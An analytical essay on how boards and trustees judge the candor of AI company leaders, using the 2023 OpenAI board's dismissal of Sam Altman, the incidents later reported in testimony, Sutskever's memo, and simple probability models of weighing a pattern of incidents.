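# How boards, investors and trustees misjudge the candor and intentions of AI company leaders

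## What a company board can see, and how OpenAI's board was set up

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that a review by the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The directors gave no example at the time. In a public post that day, Altman wrote that he had loved his time at OpenAI but did not address the charge. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

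A charge that a chief executive lacked candor is hard for directors to establish, because the chief executive controls most of the information they receive. If they suspect an executive has lost money or broken a contract, they can check the accounts or the contract, but a lack of candor is a fault in the information itself. Directors can feel well informed whether the executive is frank or misleading. Investors, donors and trustees who oversee AI companies from further away face the same difficulty, usually with less access than directors.

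Helen Toner, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, wrote twelve days later that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) interpreted the public record similarly in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*. To them, the directors seemed worried that they were losing the ability to supervise Altman at all, including the ability to tell whether he was advancing the organisation's purposes.

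### What reaches a director

A board appoints and supervises the chief executive, and dismisses him if it loses confidence in him. It does not run the company from day to day. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), investors in a typical startup take board seats to reduce the risk to their money, and use them to influence "hiring and firing senior management", pay, budgets and large decisions such as a sale.

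Outside directors serve part time. Of the three on OpenAI's board in November 2023, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Toner worked at a research centre at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. None of them worked at OpenAI, so they learned about its day-to-day work mostly from people who did.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), on file with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws that the organisation adopted in January 2016, which set out how information was to reach the board. Under these the board has to meet only once a year. Directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers have full legal protection. Every director may also examine the books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. That right mostly helps a director who already suspects something and knows which record to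 ask for, while the others believe the officers by default.

The company's finances were a partial exception. In any year in which OpenAI had to report to the attorney general and took in $2 million or more, the bylaws required an audit committee with no staff on it, which would confer with the outside auditor. The directors could therefore check management's account of the finances against the auditor's. The bylaws set up no similar way for them to learn what the company's models could do or how well its staff had tested them.

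The provision on conflicts of interest shows how much a board depends on disclosure. A contract in which an officer has a personal interest can stand if it is fair to the corporation, or if the disinterested directors know the material facts and approve it in good faith. The person best placed to give the directors those facts is often the officer with the interest.

This situation, in which the person being overseen knows more about the matter than the overseer, is called information asymmetry. Every company has some, and it is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing, since a board hires a chief executive partly to know the business better than the directors can. Fan and Nguyen argue that the gap is wider at AI companies because even experts understand the technology's risks poorly and there is no agreed measure of progress towards "benefiting humanity". The second reason seems more important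 for OpenAI. A supermarket director who doubts the chief executive's account can check it against sales, but an OpenAI director who heard that a new model was safe to release had far less to check that claim against.

Some directors could also see more than others. Three of the six worked at the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, saw things at first hand that the outside directors could learn only by asking, and he could tell them what he saw. But he worked under the chief executive, whom he was supposed to help supervise.

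### Candor, intentions and two ways to be wrong

Candor means telling overseers what they need to know without being asked, as well as not telling them falsehoods. An executive can therefore lack candor without saying anything false. An executive's intentions are what he is trying to bring about, which may differ from what he says he wants even when each of his statements is literally true.

A leader can lack candor without having bad intentions, or the reverse. For example, a chief executive might share his board's goal of releasing a new product carefully. If a tester finds a serious fault, the executive might have it repaired within a week and never mention it to the board because he regards the matter as closed. The directors would then approve the next release without knowing how close the last one came to going wrong.

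Now imagine another who reports everything. The directors of his charity see each contract before he signs it, with the risks set out fairly. Whenever he has a choice, though, he picks the option that will make the company bigger, even where another would serve the charity better. His candor about the company's affairs is complete and his goal is the wrong one. (One could object that the directors need to know his goal too, so that his candor is incomplete after all. That is fair, and it is one reason why people slide so easily from "he didn't tell us" to "he wants something else". The evidence for the two claims is still different.)

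An overseer judging an executive's candor or intentions can make two kinds of error. Missed deception is trusting an executive who is misleading the overseer. A false alarm is mistaking carelessness, haste or honest disagreement for deception. Without better information, a board can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Directors who dismiss a chief executive over the first inaccurate statement will seldom keep a liar for long, but they will also dismiss a fair number of honest people who misremembered something. Better information would reduce both errors, but an executive who is misleading the board has a strong reason to withhold it.

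OpenAI's board may have made either error, or both at different times. If Altman was misleading the directors, they had probably trusted him too much for a while before November 2023. If he was not, dismissing him was a damaging false alarm. The outcome of the struggle that followed cannot show whether he misled them, because a board can be right about an executive and still lose to him.

### The nonprofit and the company below it

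OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt charity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than they expected to raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) described the solution as a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit would control this for-profit arm, and investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor and expected later ones to be lower.

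Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board controlled the rest of OpenAI through a chain of companies, which Aprill and colleagues describe. The nonprofit owned a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC. This company was the general partner of the limited partnership in which outsiders and employees had invested, and so governed it. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another company below the partnership, and Microsoft held a minority stake in that lower company.

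The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Fan and Nguyen quote the company's statement that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Investors signed papers to that effect. Aprill and colleagues reproduce a warning to investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman held no equity directly but had a small indirect interest through an investment fund.

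OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, describes the "primary fiduciary duty" as one "to humanity", but the board's members also had the ordinary legal duties of nonprofit directors. *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), a note on the affair by the law firm Foley & Lardner, suggests that this combination may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided to dismiss Altman.

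Investors had no vote on any of it. Microsoft had no board seat even after raising its commitment to $13 billion, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders of an ordinary company can (Fortune, 2023).

Whether this was a strength depends on how far one trusts the directors. Aprill and colleagues saw the arrangement as a careful way to keep a charity's purposes ahead of very large financial incentives, provided that the directors did their part. Fried and Reiter (2026) are much more critical in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians", who decide how much of other people's profit to give up. They find only one earlier case in which such guardians could override investors, at the ice-cream maker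 Ben & Jerry's, and judge that it failed. They object to who holds the power. A more practical worry is that OpenAI's directors had fairly ordinary means of forming a view of Altman, even though they had nearly unlimited legal power to act on it.

OpenAI has since dropped the capped-profit arrangement. According to its *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

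### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were independent directors, meaning they were not executives and had no material financial tie to the company. When OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, it described the majority of its board as independent. This was true of the board after the dismissal, when three of the four remaining directors were independent, but only half of the six directors in office that morning had been.

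Fan and Nguyen question whether the directors were independent. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that they regard as a competitor of OpenAI, though he has described it as closer to a collaborator. They also describe Toner and McCauley as adherents of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and suggest that this may have swayed their decisions. Toner has denied that the board was motivated by a wish to slow OpenAI's work. None of this would make the directors wrong about Altman, but directors who own no shares in a company can still have other interests or beliefs that affect how they judge it.

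At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, left in March because his other investments risked creating a conflict of interest. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, also left that year, and the board had filled none of the three seats by November. The shrinking of the board reduced a majority from five votes to four, so the three outsiders needed only one of the founders to join them, and Sutskever did. On the old board, the same four would also have had to win over Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Nobody can know how those three would have voted, but the employees who demanded Altman's return asked for Hurd as one of the new directors, which suggests he might have backed Altman.

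Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, four votes were enough to remove a director. The directors also serve as the corporation's "members", the body that elects and removes directors, so there was nobody above them to appeal to. Members can remove a director without giving a cause. They can do it in writing, with no meeting or notice, if as many sign as would win a vote with everyone present.

Dismissing a chief executive is a decision for the board, and the rules for board decisions are stricter. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, and a meeting requires at least 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman. But four members can first remove the other two from the board in writing. The four are then the whole board and can immediately dismiss the chief executive by unanimous consent. OpenAI's announcement lists only the four as directors, which is consistent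 with that sequence but does not prove it.

The 2016 bylaws limit the board to seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, written days after the dismissal, still cites the 2016 bylaws for the rule that a majority of directors could add or remove members.

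On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company that day. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. That day more than 700 of roughly 750 employees, by Fortune's count, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and by 22 November Altman was chief executive again. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and neither Altman nor Brockman had a seat on it.

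## What OpenAI's directors were told and what they found out

The directors who dismissed Altman gave no examples in November 2023, but six incidents have come out since. Most of the detail comes from Toner's May 2024 podcast interview and from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a jury in Oakland heard in spring 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. The witnesses were under oath, but Musk's lawyers put several of them forward because their evidence helped his side.

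McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejects the accusation as a whole. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and added that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (*Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he agreed with the former colleagues who had testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

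### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in her podcast interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the claim under oath two years later, saying she first saw ChatGPT in screenshots that people had posted (live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but she took it as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

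McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time but left before the dismissal, said that all the directors had been extremely worried about "that whole massive thing happening" without anyone telling them, according to Robertson and colleagues. This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI.

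*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes a shorter version of Zilis's words, which could suggest that the directors objected before the launch. That would contradict Toner, and the fuller quotation sounds more like a complaint made afterwards. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But she also considered Altman a friend and sent him a kind message after his dismissal.

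Bret Taylor, by then the chair of OpenAI's board, said in response to the 2024 podcast that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", but he did not dispute her account of the launch. Since three former directors agree, it seems fairly safe to conclude that the board did not hear about ChatGPT in advance.

It is harder to say how serious this was. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become the company's main product. Boards don't expect a chief executive to report every small release. The launch looks like something the directors obviously needed to know about partly because ChatGPT became so successful. I would not dismiss a chief executive for this alone, and most boards probably wouldn't either.

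### The Startup Fund

The $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young AI companies. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Because he owned it, OpenAI's investors would receive none of the fund's profits. Altman responded that he did not benefit from the fund.

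In her podcast interview, Toner complained that Altman had never told the board he owned the fund, although he claimed to be an independent director. As chief executive he could not be independent in the usual sense, so her complaint makes most sense as one about his financial ties. Altman's answer could also be true, because a person can legally own a fund and take nothing from it, much as a lawyer may hold shares in his own name for a client. But the directors still needed to know who owned the fund before they could check who profited from it.

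Toner testified that no single action led to Altman's dismissal. Field and Lopatto (2026), who also covered the trial live, therefore probably go too far in saying the testimony showed that the directors removed him "primarily" because he had not been candid about the fund.

Altman handled another financial interest differently. He and Brockman had invested in Helion Energy, a company trying to produce power by nuclear fusion, and OpenAI considered a large energy contract with it. According to Local News Matters (2026), the board knew about both men's interests and neither voted on the deal. Zilis counted the proposal among the incidents that made her worry about Altman's candor. But she said the directors knew about the conflict, and that she was troubled by such a large bet on an unproven technology.

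### Two surprises at a board meeting

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a safety panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review potentially risky models before public release. In December 2022, Altman told the directors that this panel had approved three features of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Hagey calls these features "somewhat controversial".

Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had approved only one. It had not approved a feature that let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) or another that deployed it as a personal assistant.

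Of the six incidents, this is the clearest case of a director checking a statement against a record and finding it wrong, though the record could not show whether Altman knew it was wrong. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that they were rather loose at the start. An executive might have left an informal discussion believing that the panel had agreed to more than it had. But Altman was citing the panel's approval to give the directors confidence, so he should have checked first even if he believed the panel had approved.

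As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the panel reviewed it. TechCrunch reported that Rosie Campbell, who used to work on OpenAI's policy and safety teams, described the release in court.

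Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to follow its safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. In Altman's defence, Microsoft decided to release the model, and his silence counts against him only if he already knew about the release. If he did know, the omission made his statement about the three features more misleading, because directors will give less weight to a panel's approval if they know that the company's main partner has just bypassed the panel.

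### The lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the release safety panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

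Murati had checked at the time by asking Jason Kwon, the general counsel, on Slack. He replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The directors learned of the exchange from memos that Sutskever compiled for them that autumn. An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal".

As Murati recalled it, Altman said that a new version of a model didn't need a new review and that the lawyers had said so. People could honestly disagree about the first claim. The second is a question of fact, and Kwon's reply is good evidence that the lawyers had not said this. Kwon's word "impression" leaves room for a misunderstanding, for example if Altman took a casual remark as legal advice. Murati's "no" goes further, but she was giving her own understanding of what Altman knew. OpenAI's answer is about how much the incident mattered, not whether Altman's statement was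 accurate.

In Murati's account, Altman misinformed a colleague, which is evidence about his reliability but is not the same as misleading the directors. According to Local News Matters, Toner said in her deposition that Altman told the board itself that the model needed no safety review. She also said that OpenAI released it without one, but accounts conflict on whether the panel reviewed it.

Musk's lawyer described a version of these events to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, and asked him to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable standard, but his answer adds no evidence about what Altman said or to whom.

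### What Altman said about Toner's seat

In October 2023 Toner and several colleagues published a paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices and was kinder to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Altman told her the paper concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He worried that regulators would read criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems, which was a legitimate concern for a chief executive to raise, whatever the paper's merits.

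The dispute is about what Altman then told other directors. Unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking told Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to one another and suggested that the others agreed Toner should resign, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*. One of these people said Altman told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed that description of her view.

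The trial testimony was similar. According to Field and Lopatto's summary, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director said she never had. Toner has called this lying. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account Bloomberg had heard "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

A remark about McCauley's opinion could matter a lot on a board of six, because the 2016 bylaws required four votes to remove a director. Since Toner would presumably have opposed her own removal, the three co-founders would have needed either D'Angelo or McCauley to join them. If Sutskever believed that McCauley already favored removing Toner, he would have had reason to think there were enough votes, though this does not show that Altman was counting them.

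According to The Star, during the talks about his return Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors feared that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the dismissal. If the unnamed sources are right, the offer makes it harder to believe that he had reported everyone's views accurately. It is still weak evidence that he intended to deceive, because people will apologise for many things to get their jobs back.

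### How the gaps came to light

| Incident | Kind of gap | How the directors learned of it | Answer from Altman or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT | Silence | Chance: Toner saw screenshots on Twitter | Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| Startup Fund | Silence; ambiguity about what ownership meant | Later, to their surprise | Altman said that he did not benefit |
| Approval of GPT-4 features | False statement, whether or not he knew it | Document request by Toner | Altman's general denial |
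| Release in India | Silence, if Altman knew | Staff tip to McCauley | Altman's general denial |
| Legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo | Apparently false statement to Murati; intent ambiguous | Staff: Murati asked Kwon, and Sutskever told the directors | "Not a big deal" |
| Views on Toner's seat | Disputed statement; possibly a misunderstanding | Directors compared what they had heard | Altman remembers the conversations differently |

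In the three incidents that depend on something Altman said, he told people that someone else had agreed: that the panel had approved the features, that the lawyers had cleared the model, and that McCauley wanted Toner gone. People can easily get such claims wrong without meaning to deceive, because they often hear a polite or vague reply as a yes. The habit Murati described sounds less innocent. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

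Such claims are also easy to check if the listener thinks to ask the person who supposedly agreed. Toner could ask for the panel's approvals because Altman had told her they existed, and Murati could ask Kwon what the lawyers had said. Anyone planning to deceive the directors about McCauley's opinion would have been taking a large risk, since any of them could have phoned her. This makes a misunderstanding somewhat more likely, though people do tell lies that are easy to expose.

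The board could use its right to inspect the company's records to check what Altman said, but this right was nearly useless for discovering what he left out. Toner, for example, could hardly have requested documents about a release in India that she had never heard of. The directors depended on luck and on employees to learn what he had omitted.

The directors couldn't depend on employees for information either. The Star reported that staff approached them warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return, and said this showed he was "open to different points of view". Both accounts could be true, since some of the people who complained about Altman, including Murati, also wanted him back.

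### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira offer an explanation for this kind of silence in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it needs much the same information for both jobs. The chief executive wants the advice because it helps him make better decisions. But he also has projects he prefers, and a well-informed board is more likely to overrule him.

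In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive decides how much to tell the directors, who then decide how closely to monitor him. He knows that independent directors will monitor him more closely, so he tells them less. Past a certain point, a more independent board knows so little that it gives worse advice and may not even monitor better. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a "friendly" board, one that is less independent of management.

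In a simplified model, the chief executive shares information with the board when *a* is greater than *p* × *c*, where *a* is the value of the board's advice to him, *c* is his loss if the board overrules him, and *p* is how much sharing raises the chance of that. Suppose the advice is worth 3 and his loss from being overruled would be 10. With a friendly board, sharing raises the chance of being overruled by 10 percentage points, for an expected loss of 1, so he shares. With a strict board, it raises the chance by 50 points, for an expected loss of 5, so he keeps quiet.

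The release in India fits the model best. If Altman knew about it, telling the directors would have invited questions about Microsoft and the safety panel, so *p* in the example was not close to zero. But *a* was, because the directors could offer little advice about a release that had already happened.

The ChatGPT launch fits the model if Altman expected the board to delay or interfere with it. Toner's view that he was not motivated to help the board oversee him is close to the motive in the model. But if he thought ChatGPT was a minor release, he may not have told the board because it didn't occur to him, rather than because he wanted to avoid monitoring.

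The Startup Fund only partly fits the model. Disclosing Altman's ownership would have drawn attention to it, as the model would predict, but the same board knew about his interest in Helion. The difference may be that the Helion proposal came before the directors for approval, and an executive can more easily keep quiet about an arrangement on which the board has no vote.

The model is less useful for explaining the disputed statements. It explains why an executive would withhold information, which is different from telling the directors that a panel has approved something when it hasn't. A false assurance might also reduce monitoring, but someone may check it, and then the directors will probably monitor him more closely than before. The model fits the remark to Murati even less well, because she was his subordinate and had no power to overrule him.

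If Toner's account of what Altman said about her seat is right, he was trying to change the board itself, whereas Adams and Ferreira ask how a chief executive behaves towards a board whose independence is already settled. Without Toner, two of the five directors would have been independent, instead of three of six, and under Adams and Ferreira's model Altman would then have risked less by telling the board more.

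## How the directors decided the incidents formed a pattern

The directors judged Altman on the incidents as a whole. Toner told the jury that they had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She had already blamed a pattern of dishonesty in 2024, in her first long interview about the dismissal (Fortune, 2024), so she did not come up with this explanation for the trial.

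Toner could check the safety panel's approvals against a document, but she and the other directors had to infer a pattern from incidents, most of which could have had innocent explanations. How well they did so depends partly on where their evidence came from.

### A memo made on request

Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he told D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner what he thought of Altman before anyone asked him for evidence. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots.

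The directors were therefore asking for material to support an opinion they had already heard. They could have asked him, or someone with less at stake, to find out whether it was right. Someone looking for screenshots of lying will leave out the far larger number of messages in which nobody lied.

On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which has not become public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, puts the whole collection at seventy pages of Slack messages about the two men. The Brockman memo may account for the extra pages, but nobody has confirmed that.

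Sutskever sent the Altman memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and an unnamed director who received the memos recalled that he "was terrified". But a director who can't keep a document will find it harder to reread a claim or compare it with someone else's account.

Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

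### What Sutskever had seen and what he had heard

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, took him through the memo and asked how he knew what he had written.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he had checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | He was one of the two people involved |
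| Altman neither accepted nor rejected the conditions of Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI | His own recollection, at least in part | He did not know the conditions precisely |
| Altman misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | He did not ask Kwon, and did not know whether the panel reviewed the model |
| Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behavior | Murati, repeating what the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap had told her | He did not ask Lightcap |
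| Altman subtly retaliated when Murati criticised him | Material from Murati | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |

Altman rejects the memo's portrayal of him. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Sutskever had "fully believed" Murati. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to several other employees, but he did not know whether they had, and he never discussed it with them. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

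These answers are damaging, but Eddy chose the passages, and choosing weak ones helped her client. The claims also depend on Murati to different degrees. The GPT-4 Turbo section included a screenshot of Kwon's own words, which a reader could judge without relying much on Murati. She has since confirmed the exchange under oath and, according to Peters, also testified that she made sure the model went through the panel. The memo therefore seems to have been right about what Altman told her, but its author could not have told the directors whether a safety review had been skipped.

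The directors heard the Y Combinator claim at least third-hand. Altman denies that the incubator fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between the two jobs. Several of the incubator's founders and partners have since told reporters that the parting was not entirely mutual. Some of the claim may be true, but the memo alone gave the directors no good reason to believe it.

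The best first-hand example involves Pachocki. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he regarded the conflicting messages as lying, and Sutskever's lawyer objected before he could answer. The question was fair, because an executive who promises two people incompatible things may be deceiving one of them or may have changed his mind between conversations.

Sutskever still has a stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $7 billion by May 2026 according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These financial ties make his concessions about the memo, which helped the company, slightly less impressive and his refusal to withdraw the main charge more so. He said he had learned nothing since then that changed his view, and at the trial he again described Altman's conduct as "not conducive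 to any grand goal".

The directors relied on the memo but also spoke to Murati themselves, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Hearing Murati directly was better than reading her screenshots in someone else's memo, but it did not give the directors a second source, because much of the memo had come from her.

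### A year of thinking or a year of gathering

News reports differ on how long Sutskever worked on his case. Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. Observer reported that he began compiling it during the year before the dismissal. Gold and Delouya (2026) wrote in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he spent "months" on it. Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* that he spent about a year thinking about his concerns.

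Sutskever's deposition fits the last version best. He said he had considered Altman's removal for "at least a year" but rejected the word "planning", because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in 2023. He compiled the memo only after a director asked for screenshots, so he probably did not spend a year gathering material for it, though he may have kept some earlier messages.

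Wire reports differ on how long Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman. In Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, they had discussed his behavior for a long time and his removal only afterwards. In another version, they had discussed removing him "for a long time", which sounds much more like a plot.

By his own account, Sutskever had favored removing Altman for a long time before he assembled the evidence in his memo. He could still have been right, but the directors should have expected the memo to make the case for dismissal and leave out most of the case against it, and weighed it accordingly. If he had written down every troubling incident as it happened, before he decided what to do about Altman, they could have seen how often such incidents occurred.

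### From incidents to a probability

Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that its chief executive conceals things on purpose, and then learns of an incident that is twice as likely to happen if he does as if he doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The incident doubles the first number, giving odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%.

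A second incident of the same strength raises the chance to 31%, a third to 47% and a fourth to 64%. After five, the odds are 32 to 9, or about 78%. A board can therefore reach a fairly confident conclusion from incidents that each prove very little. Mowshowitz makes this argument about Altman without the numbers. He writes that no single lie is a smoking gun, but "if you add up the pattern, the result is clear".

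The calculation only works if the incidents are independent, meaning that each adds as much to the case as it would if the board had never heard of the others. If the five carry the weight of only two, the chance is 31%. (All of these numbers are invented. They show how the reasoning works and don't estimate the chance that Altman concealed anything.)

Several reports can be much weaker evidence when they come from the same source. Suppose that each of five kinds of incident happens under 80% of concealing executives and 40% of honest ones, so each is twice as likely under a concealer. One informant reports all five, and there is a 5% chance that she would have told five such stories whatever the executive had done. Together, the reports are then only about six times as likely if he is concealing something, instead of 32 times, and the board should put the chance that he is at 40%. This 5%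 doubt removes almost half of the board's confidence because it applies to everything she reported.

Selective collection is similarly misleading even if every report is accurate. An honest chief executive might make 500 statements to colleagues in a year and get 1% of them badly wrong, an average of five incidents. One who conceals things might mislead colleagues in 2% of the same number of statements, an average of ten. Someone looking for five examples will find them about 56% of the time with the honest executive and 97% of the time with the concealer. Finding five should therefore raise the board's estimate of the chance that the executive is concealing things from 10% to only about 16%. The board would learn more if it knew how many statements the collector had looked through.

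At OpenAI, the directors' own list of incidents was better evidence than the 52-page memo in that it relied less on one person. The directors had learned of the six incidents in several ways, and only the one about GPT-4 Turbo came through Murati. The memo must have looked like a great deal of additional evidence, but much of it was more testimony from her.

When the directors listed the incidents, they presumably remembered the times Altman surprised them better than the times he told them what they needed to know. Some of the incidents, such as his silence about ChatGPT, were also much weaker evidence than the factor of two used in the example.

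### How sure a board needs to be

A board deciding whether to dismiss a leader for concealment has to compare the harm from two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that he conceals on purpose, *K* the harm from wrongly keeping him, and *D* the harm from wrongly dismissing him. The expected harm is *p* × *K* if the board keeps him and (1 − *p*) × *D* if it dismisses him, so dismissal is the better choice when *p* is greater than *D* / (*K* + *D*). The board therefore doesn't have to be certain that he conceals on purpose, and when *K* is greater than *D*, it doesn't even have to think this more likely than not.

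If wrongly keeping him is three times as bad as wrongly dismissing him, the threshold for dismissal is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. Both estimates in the first example, 31% and 78%, are above it, so the board should dismiss him in either case. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which falls between the estimates, so the decision depends on whether the five incidents were really independent.

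OpenAI's directors had some reason to set *K* high. They believed they were supervising a technology that could become extremely dangerous, and the employees who might warn them were wary of speaking up. A charity's board also can't rely on a market to eventually punish a chief executive who misleads the board.

The directors seem to have underestimated the harm a dismissal would do. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The formula above also leaves out the disruption that follows a dismissal even when the board is right. If that disruption is as harmful as wrongly dismissing an honest executive, and wrongly keeping a concealer is still three times as harmful, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. Directors who mistakenly assumed the staff would barely react could have reasonably concluded from that assumption that modest evidence was enough.

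### Other explanations for the same conduct

Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director (not the Diane Yoon whom Sutskever failed to consult), thinks Altman believed what he said. She sees him as "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone who can convince himself of his changing sales pitches. She has also harshly criticized the inexperience of the board that dismissed him.

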